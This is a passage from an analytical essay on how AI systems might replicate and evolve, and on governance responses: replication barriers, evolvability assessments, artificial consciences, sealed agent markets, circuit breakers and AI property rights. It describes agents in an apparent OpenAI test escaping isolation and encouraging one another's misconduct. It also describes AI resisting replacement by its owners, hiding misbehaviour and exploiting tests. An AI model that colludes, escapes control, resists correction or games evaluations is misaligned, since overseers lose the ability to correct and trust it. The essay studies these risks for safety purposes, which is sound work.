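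Uncontrolled copying can die out even if control is incomplete, however. Suppose each escaped copy would start three more before someone shut it down. If a barrier blocks 70% of those attempts, each copy leaves 0.9 successors on average and the population dwindles, as a disease does when enough people are immune. (The barrier has to keep working. After a one-off clean-up, any survivor can multiply freely again.)

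Before the copies die out, one of them could become a variant that the barrier can't stop. At 0.9 successors per copy, one escape leads to an average of ten copies, counting the first. If one copy in 1,000 is such a variant, about one escape in 100 will produce one. A barrier that blocks 90% of attempts leaves 0.3 successors per copy and an average of 1.4 copies per escape, so only about one escape in 700 will produce one. On these invented numbers, the barrier needs a wide margin of safety, which is hard to achieve, but it doesn't have to block every attempt.

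Nothing like central control exists at the end of 2026. Some developers guard their weights and others publish them. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* argues that voluntary commitments aren't enough and calls for harmonised laws that cover loss of control, among other risks. California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's code of practice already cover loss of control, but neither requires a licence for copying. A ban on releasing agents that replicate themselves would be narrower and may have better prospects, because even Boudry, who thinks the danger is distant, supports one.

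### Noticing that a system has begun to evolve

Regulators can't restrict evolving AI until they can recognise it. Rana and Singh point out that many governance frameworks examine what a product is for, what it can do and how secure it is. An AI product could pass all three checks even if it had become a population whose members persist, change and compete. Their example is Continual Harness, a research system in which an agent rewrites its own instructions, skills and memory during one continuous run. An assessor who tested the agent early in the run might know little about how it behaves days later.

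Their evolvability risk assessment would check for the five properties described earlier, including copying, inheritance and selection. They don't say how to measure these properties or what level of each would be too high. For copying, an assessor could give agents in a sealed network some money and imitation cloud accounts, then count how many running copies each one leaves. For inheritance, the assessor could plant a change in a memory file and see how many handovers it survives. For selection, the assessor could compare how fast two variants spread.

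OpenAI's July test suggests how such an assessment could fail. If OpenAI had filled in the form beforehand, it would presumably have reported that its agents couldn't start copies of themselves, exchange messages or reach the internet. It would have been wrong about the messages and the internet. An assessment based on the design would have missed the network that formed, so assessors need to examine the running system repeatedly. Some of OpenAI's staff had seen the message boards in May and June, so assessors also need to report to someone who can stop the system.

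Rana and Singh would allow an agent's release only under fixed conditions. The agent couldn't acquire cloud computing by itself or deploy itself without supervision. It would run in an isolated environment, with an independent log of its riskier actions. It would have to pass shutdown tests that assessors specified in advance, including some in conditions unlike its training. Each variant would carry a revocable digital signature, although revoking it would stop only agents on computers that check signatures. Developers already isolate and test their agents to varying degrees, but the assessment as a whole is still a proposal.

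### Making help pay

Hendrycks would begin with the motives that developers train into AI. The danger is that an AI will do exactly what its reward specifies rather than what its developers intended. A badly chosen reward can do harm both while it lasts and when it ends, as in an anecdote he retells about colonial Delhi, where the government paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding them. When the payments stopped, the breeders released their snakes, and the city had more cobras than before.

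Hendrycks suggests a "moral parliament" to avoid relying on one set of values. The AI would simulate delegates for several moral theories, give each theory seats in proportion to how likely people think it is to be right, and act on what the delegates agree. Delegates who wanted to maximise total wellbeing might favour replacing people with happier digital minds. Kantian delegates would forbid that, but might not care much about making people happy. The two groups could agree to spare people and look after them very well. This depends on no theory having enough seats to ignore the rest, as one with 60% could if a simple majority decided.

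Hendrycks would also give agents an artificial conscience, a separate module that checks each proposed action and blocks harmful ones. Because the module is separate, it could keep working even if the agent's aims changed. The drawback is that it can also block legitimate work. The safeguards on commercial models, a rough equivalent, stopped the models from helping Hugging Face study the attack on its own servers. If a conscience does this often, companies that remove it gain an advantage. Checking an AI's honesty has a different weakness, since an AI might sincerely believe that a dangerous plan was safe. People deceive themselves too. Hendrycks cites a finding that 94% of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field.

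Lo and Zhao's results support rewarding AI systems for helping people, so that helpful behaviour can survive competition whatever the systems' motives are. People would direct money, chips and repairs to the systems that benefit them. For example, a government buying an AI system could hold back part of the price for a year, until an auditor had assessed how the system affected its users and third parties, whom a satisfied customer might overlook. Faking a year of good results would be harder than passing a test before release.

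Rewards in normal times work however rarely systems break down, whereas the effect of repairs depends on breakdowns. A hospital would therefore not have to keep its systems fragile to keep them helpful.

Someone has to pay for the checking. In the earlier example, checking cost each person 1 unit and collapsed unless about 92% of people took part. If the government used general taxation to pay checkers slightly more than 1 unit, checking would spread however few people did it at first. The government would then have to make sure the checks it paid for were real.

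Lo and Zhao also find that people should have targeted rewards in place before their control ends if they want to preserve the helpfulness they established through it. In the earlier example, a helpful lineage fell to 8% of its rival's size after 50 cycles without rewards. If people then introduce rewards that give it a 5% advantage, it needs about 53 more cycles to catch up, compared with about 258 for a 1% advantage.

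Markets already reward help that customers can see. Lo and Zhao call for institutions that would evaluate AI and direct resources to systems that really benefit people, but no institution does this for the public as a whole.

### How agents connect

Even agents with good motives can produce a bad outcome together, so some proposals concern the network itself. Hendrycks proposes a coalition against rogue AI, which he calls an "AI Leviathan" after Thomas Hobbes's term for a state to which people give up power in exchange for protection. He wants developers to build the means for such cooperation early, to avoid repeating the mistake of the internet's designers, who neglected security and left engineers patching it ever since.

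Whether the coalition could win depends on how unequally power is distributed among the AI systems. Suppose there are 100 systems, and the second most powerful has 1/2 the power of the first, the third has 1/3, and so on. The strongest then has 19% of the total power, and the others together can restrain it. If the second instead has 1/4 of the first's power, the third has 1/9, and so on, the strongest has 61% of the total and can defeat all the others combined.

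The coalition could also turn on people, so Hendrycks wants people to be part of it. He admits that humans may have little to offer advanced AI, but notes that some very unequal partnerships last. The algae inside reef-building corals can give their hosts up to 90% of the organic material they make, in return for shelter and the compounds they need. No such coalition exists, and the July agents encouraged one another's misconduct more often than they prevented it.

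Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind focus on limiting connections. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), they discuss how permeable markets between AI agents should be, meaning how freely these markets should connect to the human economy. They expect a vast and highly permeable agent economy to emerge unless people deliberately design it otherwise. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), they argue that many limited agents could reach general ability together before any one of them does alone. They propose keeping such agents in sealed or partly sealed markets, with audits, reputation systems and human oversight.

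At the port, scheduling agents could trade berths using credits that are worthless elsewhere, so a crash in the price of berths couldn't empty the port's bank account. Agents would also have to pass a checkpoint before spending real money or starting more agents. This would make it harder for an agent to spread unless it served the port well enough that the port ordered more copies. The arrangement would therefore favour agents whose success depends on the port's.

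A sealed market is less useful, though, so its owners will be tempted to open it. Seals also leak, as OpenAI's did in July.

Circuit breakers would limit the damage from a leak by halting activity automatically when something looks wrong. They could contain faults that spread too fast for a human operator, but they would sometimes trip by mistake. A breaker with a one in 10,000 chance of tripping wrongly in any minute would stop the port about once a week. The managers might well disable it, although regular stoppages would keep the staff in practice. Stock exchanges already have circuit breakers, but a network that spans ten companies may have nobody with the authority to halt it.

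Identifying agents would help with almost all of these measures. If every agent carried proof of who had deployed it, people would know whom to reward, whom to sue and whom to call when something went wrong. But a credential shows little about what an agent will do, even if it shows who is responsible for it. Agents can also steal credentials, and the July attackers used some that had leaked from Hugging Face.

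The Leviathan requires agents to communicate freely so that they can restrain a rogue, but the sealed market, Drexler's way of preventing collusion, restricts their communication. Developers could ease this conflict by limiting messages between agents while giving every agent an easy way to reach a person. Such a channel would have taken little effort to provide in July, and might have helped the few agents that considered reporting the attack.

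### Would rights make peace pay?

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. The proposal concerns future systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work and can carry out long plans. The argument doesn't depend on whether such systems are conscious. Salib and Goldstein point out that corporations already have these rights without being human.

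Under present law, AI systems are their developers' property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. An AI able to plan would foresee this and resist, and its owner would have reason to act before it did. Salib and Goldstein describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma. Some invented numbers show how it works, with each cell giving the payoff to the side making the choice:

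| | Other side keeps the peace | Other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the peace** | 5 | 0 |
| **Attack** | 8 | 2 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 2, although both would have got 5 from peace.

Threatening to punish the AI adds little, because it already expects its owner to switch it off. Salib and Goldstein argue that a bare right not to be switched off wouldn't solve the problem either, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI became more capable. Such a right also benefits one side at roughly the other's expense, so in many cases it couldn't make peace worthwhile for both. A contract to keep the peace would fail because, after a breach, there might be nobody left to sue.

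Ordinary trade is different because both sides gain from each exchange. People might provide computing power that an AI could use for its own goals, and the AI might provide a cure for a cancer. Suppose the prospect of years of such trade adds 5 to each side's payoff from mutual peace. Peace is then worth 10 to each side, so neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner, which is worth 8.

With the same numbers, this peace could be fragile, because attacking is still the best response to an attack. Each side keeps the peace only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. If trade adds 20, a likelihood of about 11% is enough. If trade adds less than 3, the original dilemma returns.

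The value of trade could fall that low once AI surpasses people at everything. Salib and Goldstein reply that people may still have a comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can produce 100 designs or carry out 10 inspections in an hour, while a person can produce one design or carry out five inspections. The AI could produce 10 designs in the time it takes to do one inspection, so it gains by paying a person anything less than the value of 10 designs to do the inspection. The economics is sound, but it shows only that some trade is worthwhile, not that people will earn enough to live on or that the AI wouldn't gain more by taking the land and electricity they use.

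Salib and Goldstein also appeal to human history, suggesting that trade may be why economically interdependent countries are less likely to go to war. The comparison with corporations is weaker, because people run corporations and a corporation can't copy itself quickly. An AI that owed money might leave the debt with an old copy and keep trading as a new one.

### Keep AI dependent, or give it a stake?

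Hendrycks advises against giving AI rights for several decades, because rights would limit people's power to influence which systems spread. He also advises against building AI that can suffer or would otherwise deserve rights. He suggests deliberately making AI depend on people, perhaps by designing it to work properly only while people are doing well. He calls this an artificial imposition that evolution may eventually get around, but thinks it could help in the short term.

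The two proposals probably apply to overlapping periods. Salib and Goldstein are writing about AI that doesn't exist yet, but they cite a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2047. Hendrycks was writing in 2023, so the several decades he refers to would probably last beyond 2047.

Lo and Zhao's model helps show what people would gain and lose by granting AIs property rights. An AI with its own money could buy spare chips and hire repair crews. In the worked example, once its repair capacity reached a fifth of people's, the prospect of human repairs would no longer favour helpfulness. If the AI owned its computers, people would also find it harder to penalise it by cutting off its computing power.

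On the other hand, paying an AI for useful work is a targeted reward. In the model, a large enough reward favours help from every copy, however well the AI can repair itself. Rights could therefore replace dependence as the reason to help, as long as people's payments stayed large relative to the AI's other gains. In the worked example, the reward had to be about 11% of a copy's normal replication. Suppose the payments start at 20%, and trade among AI systems then raises normal replication tenfold. The same payments would then equal only 2% of normal replication, which is below the level needed to favour helping.

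Enforced dependence has the opposite weakness. An AI that planned ahead and knew people were keeping it weak would have the motive for conflict that Salib and Goldstein describe. If the AI didn't plan, the dependence could still disappear, because variants that worked without people would have an advantage, and so would developers who never built the dependence in.

One compromise would let an AI earn computing time for its own projects, but not own hardware or copy itself. The AI would then have something to lose, and people would keep control of its reproduction. But the AI would have reason to distrust the arrangement, because people could cancel it whenever they liked. An independent trustee could hold the computing time, though a government could overrule the trustee. The arrangement would also fail with an AI that wanted to copy itself above all else.

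The argument for giving today's agents rights is weak. They don't yet match Salib and Goldstein's description, and property held in an agent's name might mostly shield the company behind it from liability. The argument would become stronger if people could no longer reliably switch AI off, but by then people might also have less to offer in trade.

### Conditions and the outcomes they favour

| Condition | Outcome it favours | Strength of the support |
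|---|---|---|
| People decide what gets copied and can judge the results | Control kept, and AI that suits whoever is choosing | Good: animal breeding and most AI development so far |
| People decide what gets copied but rely on tests that AI can exploit | AI that looks better than it is | Good: repeated examples in AI training and digital evolution |
| AI copies itself on computers that nobody supervises | Parasitism and evasion | Good for microbes and digital organisms, untested for AI |
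| An AI spreads mainly because its users prosper | Mutualism | Good in biology, plausible for AI |
| AI needs people, but people help every system equally | Systems that leave the helping to others | Sound reasoning and a formal model, but no data on AI |
| AI needs people's repairs, and people repair mainly helpful systems | Some help, perhaps too little for people to survive | A formal model with invented values |
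| Rewards cover the cost of helping and reliably reach helpful systems | Lasting help, even from AI that can repair itself | A formal model, with a parallel in soybean roots |
| Severe penalties, and tests that are easy to fake | Pretended help or escape | A formal model, and experiments in which AI hid misbehaviour |
| People forget how to manage without AI | Gradual loss of control, even if AI stays helpful | Plausible, mostly from history |
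| Compartments and automatic circuit breakers | Faults that stay small enough to correct | Sound reasoning, but the July test's isolation failed |
| AI can own property and gains a lot from trading with people | Peace while the trade lasts | Game theory and comparisons with human trade, untested for AI |
| AI can own property and gains little from people | Neglect or domination | The same game theory and a bargaining model, untested for AI |
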